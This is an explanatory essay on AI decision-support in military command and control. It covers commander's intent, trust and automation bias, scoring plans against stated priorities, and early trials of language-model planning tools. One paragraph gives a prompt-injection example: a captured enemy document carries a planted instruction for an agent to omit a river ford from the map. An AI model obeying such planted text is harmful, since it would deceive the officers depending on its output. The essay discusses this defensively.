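# Commanders' meaning, machine advice and trust in military command and control

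## Command, intent and trust: the basic ideas

Command and control is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that support it. For most of history, those systems were maps and messengers, and later radios. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) software that processes intelligence, proposes targets and drafts plans. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study written for Danish defence policymakers, describes a shift from using AI in single weapons to using it in planning and commanding whole operations, as seen in Ukraine and Gaza.

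A commander who takes advice from such software has two problems. The advice has to serve what the commander wants, which may be written in a few sentences or not written down, and the commander has to judge how much to trust the advice. Both problems are older than computers, and armies have long had habits for handling them between people.

### From mission to order

A commander's staff, made up of officers with specialties such as intelligence or supply, does most of the planning. In the U.S. Army, the staff follows a fixed sequence called the military decision-making process. *Staff Organization and Operations*, an older Army manual, lists seven steps: receiving the mission, analyzing the mission, developing courses of action, analyzing them, comparing them, approving one, and producing orders. A course of action is a candidate plan for accomplishing the mission.

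Suppose a brigade, a force of a few thousand soldiers, has the mission of stopping a retreating enemy from crossing a river. The staff first works out where the crossings are, how strong the enemy is, and how much time and fuel the brigade has. The commander states what success would look like. The staff then sketches several courses of action, perhaps a helicopter landing at the main bridge or a fast tank advance along the valley road, and plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses. It compares the results and recommends one course. The commander chooses, often with changes, and the staff writes the order in five standard paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. During planning, the brigade sends out warning orders so that the units below it can start preparing.

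Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, treat the whole process as a way of managing information, in which a great deal of detail flows up from the field and short directives flow down. They write that it is slow because staff officers collect data by hand, reconcile spreadsheets from systems that do not connect, and prepare briefings that soon go out of date. Units short of time often skip steps, according to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a U.S. Army handbook. Much of AI's appeal is that it might let staff officers work through several courses of action in the time they now have for one.

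### Acting on the purpose of an order

An order may be out of date within hours, however good the staff work. The U.S. Army's manual on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), deals with this through mission command, in which superiors state what they want achieved and why, and subordinates decide how. The idea goes back to Prussian reformers who concluded, after Napoleon had beaten their army, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did.

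Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits events. The U.S. Army tells commanders to write it themselves and, where possible, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask about anything unclear. It should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

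The U.S. Marine Corps' basic manual, *Warfighting*, contains an order in the typical form: "Control the bridge in order to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river." The first half is the task and the second half is the intent. The Marines rank intent above task because a change in the situation can make the task pointless while the purpose still holds. Suppose a lieutenant whose platoon holds that bridge learns that the enemy has found a ford two kilometres upstream and is wading across. If she stays at the bridge, as the task requires, the enemy will escape, so she has to move to the ford to serve the intent.

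With a working radio, she would report and propose the move. If she cannot reach her captain, U.S. Army doctrine requires her to depart from the order, but also to weigh whether the move would disrupt the wider operation. For example, another company might be due to cross the bridge at dawn and need it held. The one-sentence order does not include that information, so she would have to know or guess it from something else.

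Real cases are more complicated than the lieutenant's. On 7 March 1945 Brigadier General William Hoge's troops reached the Rhine at Remagen, where the Americans had expected the Germans to destroy the railway bridge. *A Rhine Bridge at Remagen*, a chapter of the U.S. Army's official history, sets out his orders. His division was to make its main effort towards a smaller river, the Ahr. Its field order did not mention taking the Remagen bridge, and the corps above it had directed it to "cut by fire", meaning to use artillery to deny the Germans use of the bridge. Bigelow, a U.S. Army command historian, writes that the mission of the column at Remagen was to seize two riverside towns. Hoge saw that the bridge was still standing. He reckoned that he might lose a platoon if the Germans blew it up while his men were on it, and a battalion if they blew it up after his men had crossed. He ordered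 the column to get there as fast as it could, and his men took the bridge intact.

This was only partly a case of initiative overriding orders, because Hoge had good reason to think that the people above him wanted the bridge. The day before, the operations chief of First Army had ruled that troops should capture bridges wherever possible. The corps commander had told Hoge's superior by telephone that his name would "go down in glory" if he got the one at Remagen, and that superior had raised the possibility with Hoge. Hoge's evidence came from conversation, and someone reading only the field orders would have missed it.

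### What decision-support systems do

A decision-support system is software that analyses information and offers assessments, targets or plans that a human may accept or reject. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) exclude software that steers a weapon, such as missile guidance. They group the remaining uses into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and note that vendors' products tend to cover all of these.

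Some of the simpler systems fuse data, combining reports from drones, satellites and radio intercepts so that an enemy column sighted by three sources appears on the map only once. The U.S. Army's Maven Smart System does this with feeds from many sensors. Other software labels objects using a classifier, a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to a category, such as "tank". Matei and Reed report that Ukraine's Avengers software detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once.

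Target nomination goes further than labelling. The system proposes a person, object or place for attack, before anyone has approved a strike. The label "tank" describes only what is in a picture, but nominating the tank as a target also implies that it belongs to the enemy, that it is still there, and that it is a lawful target worth the ammunition.

Software can also draft courses of action. The newer products do this with a large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. Palantir and Scale AI, two American companies, have both advertised decision-support products built on such models. Probasco and colleagues found that in some early demonstrations a single assistant identified enemy units, looked up facts about the countries at war, generated courses of action and sent commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. They don't object in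 principle to language models on a staff, but they worry that if an assistant has no clear limits and officers use it through ordinary conversation, they may be tempted to give it jobs that nobody has tested it on.

### Checking a label and checking a plan

Testing a classifier is straightforward in principle. Testers collect images for which they know the right answer, run the classifier on them and count its mistakes. In use, an officer can often check the classifier's answer by looking at the picture. The error rate from the test holds only while conditions in the field resemble those in the test, and they may not. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. If it were trained on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Sometimes the picture is too poor for a person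 to do better than the machine, but the question "is this a tank?" still has a right answer, and somebody can usually find it.

An officer cannot check a military plan against a known correct answer. Suppose a language model proposes sending one battalion up the valley road to the bridge and holding another in reserve. The officer can check whether the road exists, whether the trucks have enough fuel and whether the bridge will bear a tank. But the central claim, that this plan will stop the enemy better than the alternatives, depends on what the enemy does next. Probasco and colleagues compare such questions to asking what an opponent will play in rock, paper, scissors. More data may help a little, but some uncertainty will remain.

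The outcome is also weak evidence of whether the brigade chose the right plan, because it carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have gone. This is one reason why a run of past successes is weak support for the next plan. The difficulty predates language models. Militaries have used mathematical models of combat for decades, and researchers have adequately validated few of the tactical and operational models that are not based on physics.

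Language models can invent persuasive reasons for a recommendation, and these tend to match what the user expects to hear rather than the process that produced the recommendation. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. Reading the argument for a plan may therefore be a poor way for an officer to check it. It is better to compare the plan's assumptions one by one with other evidence, although this takes up some of the time the software was supposed to save.

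### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. An officer at the river makes an error of commission if he shells a line of refugees' lorries because the software has labelled them as military bridging vehicles. He makes an error of omission if he leaves the ford unwatched because his screen shows nothing there.

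Probasco and colleagues associate the bias with untrained users and expect it to be worst in tasks that involve large amounts of data, because people assume computers are better at them. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* adds time pressure as a factor, and predicts that junior leaders will scrutinise recommendations less as their confidence in the software grows. A wartime headquarters has to handle large amounts of data under time pressure.

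Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. An officer who once saw the software mistake a barn for a missile launcher and ignores it for the rest of the campaign may be showing this aversion. People are said to forgive each other's mistakes more easily than a machine's. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points to public anger when a robot taxi hits a child, but does not test this observation.

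Calibrated trust lies between the two and means relying on the system more or less depending on how reliable it is for the task at hand. Each piece of advice can have one of four outcomes.

| | The officer follows it | The officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Good result | Lost benefit; typical of algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Harmful act or missed threat; typical of automation bias | Good catch |

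An alarm system's silence counts here as advice that nothing is there. A single case in the bottom-left cell does not prove bias, because someone who follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally make a mistake by following it, and may still have been sensible to rely on it.

Efforts to stop officers following wrong advice can make them reject more right advice. Suppose a system gives a hundred recommendations, eighty of them right. An officer who follows them all makes twenty errors. A briefing on automation bias then makes him warier but no better at telling good advice from bad, so he rejects thirty of every hundred recommendations at random. On average, he rejects six wrong recommendations and twenty-four right ones. He now follows fourteen wrong recommendations instead of twenty, but his total errors rise from twenty to thirty-eight. If a share *p* of the advice is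 right and the officer rejects a share *r* of it at random, his error rate is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) + *pr*, which equals (1 − *p*) + *r*(2*p* − 1). More random rejection therefore means more errors whenever the advice is right more than half the time.

That sum treats all errors as equal, and in targeting they plainly are not. If following a wrong recommendation does five times the harm of rejecting a right one, the wary officer causes slightly less harm, 94 units against 100. But rejecting every recommendation would cause only 80, so on these figures the brigade should switch the system off.

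The officer can reduce both kinds of error at once only by getting better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. If he rejects fifteen of the twenty wrong recommendations and only four of the eighty right ones, he makes nine errors in all. To do this he needs information about the case in front of him, such as a second sensor's view or the knowledge that this classifier does badly in snow. He can often get such information when he is judging a label, but much less of it is available when he is judging a plan.

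### Trusting a subordinate and relying on a tool

The lieutenant's captain also has to decide how far to rely on someone else's judgement, which armies also call trust. The U.S. Army bases this trust on competence, character and commitment, and expects it to grow slowly through shared experience. The U.S. Marine Corps wants its people to know one another well enough to communicate implicitly, with a few familiar phrases or by anticipating each other's thoughts. That familiarity might let the lieutenant know, or at least suspect, that the company is due at dawn.

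Writers disagree about whether the word "trust" fits software. Balis and O'Neill (2022) note in *Trust in AI* that traditional definitions of trust assume a belief in the other party's goodwill as well as its competence. Today's AI has no intentions, good or bad, so some writers hold that the term is misplaced. Others argue that nobody needs to trust an AI, because engineers can build it for accountability and the law can hold people answerable for its failures. Balis and O'Neill keep the word but use it to mean positive expectations about how the system will perform, with no assumption about motive.

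This disagreement is partly about vocabulary, but defining trust as an expectation of performance leaves out something that mission command uses. Such expectations come from situations like those already seen. The captain relies on the lieutenant most in a situation that neither of them foresaw, where he counts on her to want what he wanted and to work out what it now requires.

The difference between trusting a subordinate and relying on a machine can be exaggerated. In large-scale combat, units change hands so often that commanders have to assume, based on common doctrine and training, that people they have never met are basically competent. That is somewhat like relying on a piece of equipment because it passed its tests. Human subordinates also misread intent, sometimes disastrously.

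Under U.S. Army doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and the subordinate is accountable to the commander for how she uses that authority. If the lieutenant leaves the bridge and turns out to be wrong, she answers to her captain, and he answers to his own superiors for her. If the captain adopts a bad plan from a language model, no subordinate answers to him for it, although Balis and O'Neill point out that anyone who relies on a mature system also relies on its supplier. Knowing that she will have to answer for her decisions also gives the lieutenant a reason to admit when she is unsure. Whether software signals uncertainty depends on how its makers built it.

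## Software that reads a commander's written intent

To compare plans for a commander, software needs some version of what the commander wants. Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) note in *How a machine can understand the command intent* that people have had to program this in by hand, which is slow. An officer can paste the written order into a large language model and ask for a plan, which seems to avoid that work. But the commander wrote the order for people who already knew a good deal about him, the unit and the war.

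### What an order leaves open

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Jamie Freestone argues that ordinary language is the bottleneck and will remain so even as language models improve.

In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer will need. Freestone borrows a list of the ways English differs from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Words have several meanings, and several phrases can mean the same thing. To understand "she", a listener has to remember who was mentioned earlier, and to understand "here", the listener has to know where the speaker is. Readers also supply unstated facts. If they read that Ralph is an elephant and that elephants have tusks, they conclude that Ralph has his own tusks, although neither statement rules out the herd sharing one set.

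The lieutenant's order to control the bridge and stop the enemy escaping has gaps of both sorts. To "control" a bridge could mean standing on it or covering it with machine guns from a hill. "The enemy" could mean the main column or every straggler. The lieutenant can clear up these ambiguities with a question if the radio works. The order also leaves out how many of her soldiers the bridge is worth, whether she may blow it up, and what to do about refugees who want to cross. Nothing in the wording shows that these are missing, so she may not think to ask and her captain may not think to tell her.

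Armies have long tried to make orders less ambiguous. Freestone points out that phonetic alphabets, fixed formats for orders and the rule that a radio operator reads a message back all move English part of the way towards a programming language. Many commanders have had to manage without them. Freestone's examples of vague orders include the one that led to the charge of the Light Brigade in 1854. Lord Raglan could see from the heights which guns he meant, but the cavalry in the valley could not and charged the wrong ones.

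Subordinates fill the remaining gaps from shared background. Schadd and colleagues call some of this background implicit intent. For example, nobody has to tell officers with a common education and outlook to avoid casualties. Freestone quotes them and concludes that neither a person nor a machine could extract such intents from the words alone, so the recipient has to know them already or find them in the surroundings.

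That seems right, but it applies to the lieutenant as much as to a language model. Freestone also needs to show that the machine lacks the background if the problem is to be special to machines, and the evidence on that is mixed. General military background is in print, and a model can learn it. *SALUTE* (2026), a set of test questions on defence, includes one on why a unit would put off establishing its surveyed reference points while GPS is working. Two small general-purpose models, with about eight billion parameters each, chose a plausible wrong answer. A model that the researchers had adapted to defence material chose the right one and beat its unadapted counterparts on all eight of the benchmark's tasks.

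Local background is harder, because no manual records that another company is due at the bridge at dawn, or that this particular colonel says "if possible" when he means "do it". Freestone notes that the models of 2025 forgot a user's special terms when the session closed. Freestone grants that a model that learned continually from its users would pick up their habits and unspoken assumptions, much as close colleagues do, but still advises the Australian Army to freeze its models on deployment and to avoid continual learning until matching safety measures exist. Part of the gap would therefore come from security policy rather than from English.

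Ambiguous wording matters more with agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because they turn words into actions. Freestone imagines someone asking an agent for a flight to Melbourne next Wednesday at around 7. The airline's booking form needs one date and one time, so the agent has to choose which Wednesday and whether 7 means morning or evening. The completed form doesn't show that the request was ambiguous. Similarly, an agent's request to a drone would contain exact coordinates even if the sentence behind it was vague.

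An agent can also mistake whose intent it should follow. Programming languages keep instructions apart from data, but a language model receives both as text in the same stream. An adversary can exploit this through prompt injection, planting text that the model will treat as an instruction. Suppose an agent reads captured documents for a brigade, and one of them contains a sentence telling it to leave the ford off the map. A staff officer would know not to take orders from the enemy, but the agent might follow the instruction and omit the ford.

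Freestone would therefore confine language models and agents to low-stakes work such as summarising and translating, and would not let agents issue orders or connect directly to command-and-control systems. Freestone thinks that misunderstanding orders only as often as people do would not be good enough for machines, because people can be held accountable for their mistakes, including by court martial, and agents cannot.

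### From a paragraph to a score

Schadd and colleagues tried to make software that could process a commander's freely written intent, so that a simulated war game could rate many courses of action against it. The tool first analysed the commander's language and grammar to find the relevant information. It then showed the commander a visual representation of what it had found. This served as a back brief, the military practice of having a subordinate explain an order back in their own words. Finally, the tool produced a computable measure of effectiveness, a formula that gives each simulated plan a number.

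Such a tool might pick out an enemy force, a river and the word "prevent" from the bridge order. It might draw the enemy on the near bank and prompt the commander to confirm this. It could then score each plan by the share of enemy vehicles that had not crossed when the simulation ended.

Schadd and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of how well a tool understands an intent, and they presented their results to platoon commanders of the Dutch 11th Airmobile Brigade. The tool understood more than these commanders had expected, and they appreciated the chance to check its reading. Their reaction is encouraging evidence that officers would use such a tool, but weaker evidence that it had their intent right, because their surprise depended partly on how little they had expected. A commander can see from a map that the tool has picked the wrong bridge more easily than he can tell whether the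 formula behind the map will rank plans as he would. The researchers call the formula a first step.

A tool of this kind can fail at any of its steps. It may misread a sentence, or draw a picture that omits something the commander took for granted. The formula may also reward the wrong thing. For example, a score that counts only enemy vehicles on the near bank would give the highest score to a plan that destroyed the town around them.

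Replacing English with a formal language would help with the misreading but do little about the other problems. Norway and the Netherlands worked on sending orders from their command systems to a commercial simulator in one such language, Coalition Battle Management Language. *Battle Management Language capable Computer Generated Forces* reports that the orders generally addressed a whole company, while the simulator could carry out only its own built-in tasks, so a person or additional software had to decide what the order meant for each vehicle.

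Newer designs follow much the same outline. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes to extract the higher commander's intent from the written order by text analysis, and later to play several friendly courses of action against the enemy's most likely one. The paper adds that planners must keep updating their analysis with information from the battlefield. That is sensible, but the system still takes the intent from the written order at the start, and at Remagen the written order did not contain the wish to take the bridge.

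An experiment with the board game Risk gives a better idea of how much intent a reader can recover from text. Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2022), in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*, had each of 230 online participants place 14 troops on a map and record their intent by rating six goals and choosing up to eight constraints. For example, players rated the goal of maximising battles from −100 (fight as little as possible) to 100 (fight as much as possible). They then described their strategy in ordinary English, in about a hundred words on average. The researchers could check a reader's interpretation of each description against the goals and constraints the player had recorded.

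They trained a small language model (125 million parameters) on these descriptions and tested it on thirty they had held back. They gave the same thirty to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, and to human readers who had done a tutorial and seen a worked example. For scoring, the researchers divided each goal's scale into five bands.

| | Goals right, out of 6 | Constraints right, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
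| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.10 | 3.80 |
| Human readers | 1.87 | 4.28 |

Picking bands at random would get 1.2 goals right. The trained model beat the people, who recovered fewer than a third of the goals. Unlike a lieutenant reading her captain's orders, they didn't know the writers. But their text was easier than most orders, because the players wrote their descriptions straight after filling in the goals and may have reused the wording. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its result is no guide to current models.

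Better models may not solve the problem with goals, however. Tambwekar and colleagues suspect that players used the rating scale differently, so the same number meant different degrees of eagerness. If so, a player's description does not determine the number, and even a skilled reader has to guess it.

### Weights that nobody stated

Such guesses can decide which plan ranks first. Suppose a brigade commander writes, "Secure the crossing at the town quickly, with few losses, and spare the town as far as possible." A simulation predicts these results for the staff's two plans.

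| | Through the town | Around, by the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 hours | 14 hours |
| Own casualties | 30 | 20 |
| Buildings destroyed | 60 | 10 |

To add hours to casualties, the tool has to put them on a common scale. Say it counts 20 hours, 50 casualties and 100 destroyed buildings as 100 penalty points each. The route through the town then gets 30 points for time, 60 for losses and 60 for damage. The ford gets 70, 40 and 10. The tool multiplies each figure by a weight and adds the results:

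*S* = *w*ₜ*T* + *w*ₗ*L* + *w*ₔ*D*

Here *T*, *L* and *D* are the penalties for time, losses and damage. The three weights add up to 1, and the lower total is better.

| Weights (time / losses / damage) | Through the town | By the ford | Tool recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 45 | 49 | Town |
| 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.25 | 46.5 | 46 | Ford |
| 0.40 / 0.30 / 0.30 | 48 | 43 | Ford |

Moving a twentieth of the total weight from time to damage reverses the recommendation. The difference between the plans, town minus ford, is −40*w*ₜ + 20*w*ₗ + 50*w*ₔ. If the weight on losses stays at 0.30, this becomes 90*w*ₔ − 22, so the ranking reverses when the weight on damage is about 0.244. The commander's sentence fits all three rows of the table. Asking him for the weights would not help much, since few people could say whether they meant 0.20 or 0.25.

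The choice of scale can also change which plan wins, though less visibly. If the tool had set 100 points at 30 hours instead of 20, the ford would win by about 37 to 40 even with the first set of weights. A weighted sum may also be the wrong kind of formula. If the enemy will reach the river in twelve hours, a plan that takes fourteen is useless however many buildings it saves. Time is then a deadline, which Tambwekar and colleagues would call a constraint, and the tool will treat it as one only if somebody specifies it or the tool infers it from the purpose.

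A back brief in words would not reveal the weights the tool was using, because the commander would agree that "You want speed, low losses and little damage" is a fair paraphrase whatever they were. It would be more useful to show him that going through the town saves eight hours but leads to ten more casualties and the loss of fifty more buildings. He can judge that trade-off without knowing about weights. The tool could also report that the two plans are nearly level and that a slight change of priorities would reverse their ranking, so he knows that the decision is really his.

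*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating groups of AI systems, describes the translation of human intent into numerical rewards as "inherently lossy". It recommends instead stating objectives in language, which a language model can apply by drawing on what the words mean. The criticism of numerical rewards is fair, but a model that recommends one of these two plans has still traded hours against houses, and an officer no longer has a weight to inspect. Testers could estimate the trade-off only indirectly, by giving the model many pairs of plans and recording which it picks.

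### Understanding an intent and acting on it

James Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, goes further than Freestone. He objects to the machine as a reader of intent more than to the language the intent is written in. He argues that machines cannot reliably supply the understanding that command requires, even as a complement to human judgement.

The title refers to a cycle described by the American strategist John Boyd, in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. Johnson considers orientation the important part, because observations mean little without the mixture of experience, culture and fresh information that people use to make sense of them. Machine learning, he argues, finds patterns in past data, but war keeps producing situations with no close precedent. People can reason from a few clues to the best explanation, whereas an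 algorithm keeps pursuing the goal it was given even as events make that goal less suited to the situation. He lists commanders' intentions, law and moral leadership among the things machines cannot handle, and he thinks engineers cannot patch the technical weaknesses because they are structural.

The point about drifting goals describes some software well. A system told to hold a bridge would keep holding it even as the enemy waded across upstream. The simulation tool has the same weakness because its weights are fixed. But in a note, Johnson limits his argument to "narrow" AI, such as facial recognition and Siri, and he writes of algorithms that are static, predefined and isolated from the wider situation. His argument may not cover a language model that is given the order, the map and the last hour's radio traffic. He also allows that a more general AI, if one were possible, could complete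 the whole cycle without people, although he expects that it would give little weight to the ethics of war.

One reply to Johnson is that the captain only needs the recipient to go to the ford, not to understand anything in this rich sense. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) gives reasons to think that agents built on language models could do this. According to the paper, they can interpret radio transcripts, intelligence reports and operators' notes together, set their own sub-goals and reorder them as things change, keep a record of what has happened, and decide when to ask a person. Such an agent could connect a report of soldiers wading across with the words "prevent the enemy from escaping" and propose the move. Current models also easily resolve much of the ambiguity on Pinker's list. For example, they will say that Ralph the elephant does not share his tusks.

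This reply works for the ford, which is an easy case. It is weaker in unforeseen situations, which are what an intent is mainly for, because earlier test results count for less there, as they do for a classifier in unfamiliar terrain. So Johnson's worry about novelty stands even without his claims about understanding. The paper on the kill chain also describes abilities, but an agent can have an ability without using it correctly nine times in ten. The ability to decide when to ask matters most here, and an agent that asks too rarely would do more harm than one whose users know it cannot ask.

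Matei and Reed, who expect AI to strengthen mission command, divide the work differently. The software manages the volume of information, and the person on the spot acts on the intent. In a scene they describe, an operator named Shevchenko requests a strike based on the few facts that matter to his mission, while analysts at headquarters are still working through the rest. A human still makes the judgement, but the software has to pick out the facts that matter, which requires some interpretation of the mission's purpose. If it filters out the report about the ford, the lieutenant cannot consider that report when she decides what to do.

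### What a test would have to look like

Testing how machines behave could settle whether Johnson is right if he means that they will act wrongly when events depart from the plan, but not if he means that they have no inner grasp of war.

*OrbitTAMP* (2026), which concerns spacecraft rendezvous and has no military content, shows part of a fair test design. The researchers first recorded what the operator intended in a filled-in specification, then generated the command from templates. They used no language model for either step, so they knew exactly what each command meant. They also instructed the model under test to leave blank any field that the command did not settle, so that they could tell when it guessed. The limitation is that a template puts into the command whatever the tester wants the model to find, whereas real orders leave things out by accident.

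A military version would need real commanders. Each would privately record what he wanted from an operation, including which outcome he preferred in each of several pairs, and then write the order as he usually does. The testers would change the situation and give the order and the change to a subordinate who knows him well, to a competent officer from another unit, and to a language model with the same documents as that officer. Each would answer what the commander now wanted, and he would record his own answer before seeing theirs. In some cases the material would not contain the answer, and the right response would be to ask.

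The difference between the two officers' results would measure how much shared history helps. If the model did as well as the familiar subordinate on changes that nobody had planned for, Johnson's claim would have little practical importance. If it only matched the officer from another unit, that would support Freestone's emphasis on context. A model that did well on ordinary changes but badly on strange ones would support Johnson's claim, whatever one thinks about machine understanding.

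*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to one part of this in a simulated checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots. Four small open models each received ten commands. For each command, the system looked up the three most relevant standing rules and added them to the model's instructions. One command, to send all assets to the east gate immediately, conflicted with a rule to keep at least one asset at every gate. Some models sent several assets east and left other gates uncovered, while others changed or refused the command. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded on all ten commands, and LLaMA-3.1-8B on eight by a lenient standard and seven by a strict one.

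The test used ten commands, so a single result moves a model's score by ten percentage points. Solanki and colleagues also took the lenient verdicts from the same language model they were testing, given a different prompt. The larger problem is that their strict standard counted obeying the command as a failure because it broke the rule. But a commander who says "all" and "immediately" may know the rule and be overriding it because the attack is coming from the east. Neither the command nor the rule shows whether he meant to override it. A good subordinate who could reach him by radio would ask, but the experiment had no commander to ask.

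Larger military tests from 2026 cover law, ethics and tactics rather than a commander's intent. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested 21 commercial models with 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and the U.S. military's ethics regulation, and found critical gaps. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945 and reports severe weaknesses. These results matter to anyone who wants to put a model on a staff, but a model could know the law and tactics thoroughly and still misjudge how many hours a particular colonel would give up to save a town.

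## Language models as planners and simulated commanders

Staff officers have begun planning with language models before anyone has established how well the models interpret what a commander wants. Three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade, 101st Airborne Division, describe doing so in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the U.S. military academy at West Point. They write that while the brigade was training at Fort Polk, Louisiana, its staff used AI tools to help produce three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each.

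The U.S. Army expects a headquarters to spend no more than a third of the available time on its own planning and to leave the rest to the units below it. An order that takes 23 hours to produce therefore suits an operation about three days away. The captains say that most brigades are much slower in this kind of training, but they give no times for other brigades. They are also describing their own work, and they do not name the tools they used.

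### What the 101st gave to the tools

| Planning step | AI tools | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the mission | Pulled tasks, constraints and deadlines out of the division's order | Checked the list and sent a warning order within an hour |
| Analysing the mission | Drafted a structured analysis | Settled the essential tasks, assumptions and risks |
| Developing courses of action | Wrote none of them | Built them by hand at the map |
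| Coordinating the plan | Generated hard questions about its weak points | Worked through the questions in a meeting |
| Writing the order | Drafted it and kept timelines and task lists consistent | Checked and signed it |

The captains consider turning speech into a draft order the most important of these uses. Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer put on a headset, stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed what they said. Thirty minutes later, the staff had a first draft in the Army's standard format. Normally somebody takes notes and rewrites them as an order, and the captains say the commander's intent often gets lost in the process.

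Working from speech might preserve some of what written orders leave out, such as the wish to take the bridge at Remagen. But a transcript records only what people say aloud, and at Fort Polk the main speaker was the plans officer rather than the commander.

The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander developed the courses of action themselves. The captains argue that this step takes imagination, a feel for terrain and a sense of how much risk the commander will accept. The staff also did not use the tools to write the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires or accept risk, because they regard these as the decisions the Army commissions officers to make. The staff set these limits on principle, without testing the tools on courses of action, so the rotation provides little evidence of how well the tools would have done.

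Others want to automate this step. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, whose lead author works at South Korea's defence ministry, argues that faster units and longer-range weapons are making it harder to plan by hand. It also acknowledges that few tests of complete systems have been published.

The tools at Fort Polk made mistakes in the work they were given. They got unit designations wrong, swapped phase lines (lines on a map that troops use to coordinate an advance), and invented names for control measures that were not in the division's order. Some of their travel time estimates were off by thirty to sixty minutes. Any of these errors could have caused units to miss a meeting or soldiers to fire on their own side. The captains write that section chiefs caught the errors because they did not assume a polished draft had been checked. That is plausible,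 but the captains can list only the errors that somebody noticed.

Missing tasks are harder to notice than wrong ones. The list of tasks that the tools drew from the division's order included implied tasks, which the order does not state but the brigade must do to succeed. An officer who reads "cross the river at the old mill" on the list can compare it with the order. If the tool has left out an implied task, such as first clearing refugees from the road, he has to think of it himself, and he has less reason to try when the list looks tidy.

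### Marines who asked outside their own field

Students at Marine Corps schools mostly used language models to widen their view of a problem. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes Hermes, an experimental model that volunteers from Scale AI prepared for an exercise at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. The students had to plan how to deter an adversary without fighting. The volunteers gave the model doctrine, public intelligence and academic work on deterrence.

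The students asked Hermes about trade links, election dates and Chinese infrastructure projects, subjects a military planner might not know well. They also asked how an adversary used its diesel submarines. According to Jensen and Tadross, the answers helped students form hypotheses and refine their courses of action. Tadross worked for Scale AI, and the article reports no comparison with students who planned without the model, so it is better evidence of what the students asked than of how much the answers helped.

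The Marine Corps' Command and Staff College ran a longer trial in 2024–25, when a few students had a language model in four of the year's five planning exercises. In *Human-Machine Planning*, Chapa and Cantu (2025) drew on student surveys and the vendor's usage data and found that the students used the model most in mission analysis, when a team is still gathering ideas, and less once the team had begun to settle on a plan. Students who kept using it later rated its answers more highly. That may mean that practice helped, or that students who got poor answers had stopped using it.

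Students also used the tool more when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when he was assigned to be a supply or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students worked in their own fields, found its answers redundant, and often asked each other instead.

Chapa and Cantu explain that a model has more to offer a novice than an expert. But this also means students relied on the tool where they were least able to spot its mistakes. The section chiefs at Fort Polk could catch an invented control measure because they knew their own part of the plan, but an artillery officer filling in as a supply planner may not know that a fuel figure is absurd. Chapa and Cantu recommend making teams compare their analysis with the model's at set points in the process. Experts would then see the model's answers too, provided they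 have done their own analysis first.

### A plan that ignored its limits

In a wargame at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025, one team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI planning tool running GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Because of earlier experience, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the outset. Once the rules allowed it, the team immediately asked Donovan for solutions. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report that the resulting plan looked valid but took no account of limited resources.

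The players noticed the problem thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf interpret this as both automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first proposal one hears. They think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Leaving a shortage out of a plan makes the plan look tidier because it also leaves out the choice the shortage forces. Suppose a plan has two battalions crossing a river at different places, but the brigade has equipment to bridge it at only one. Somebody will have to decide which battalion waits and what the brigade gives up as a result. Officers who build the plan by hand are likely to notice the shortage as they allocate equipment, while officers who receive a finished plan may not notice it until they reach the river.

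Asking another language model to check the plan may not help. *IFPV* (2026), a paper on a planning system that combines language models with detailed simulation, warns that checks by language models alone may go no further than "textual plausibility or subjective scoring". A good simulation would expose the missing bridge, but it would not show which battalion mattered more to the commander.

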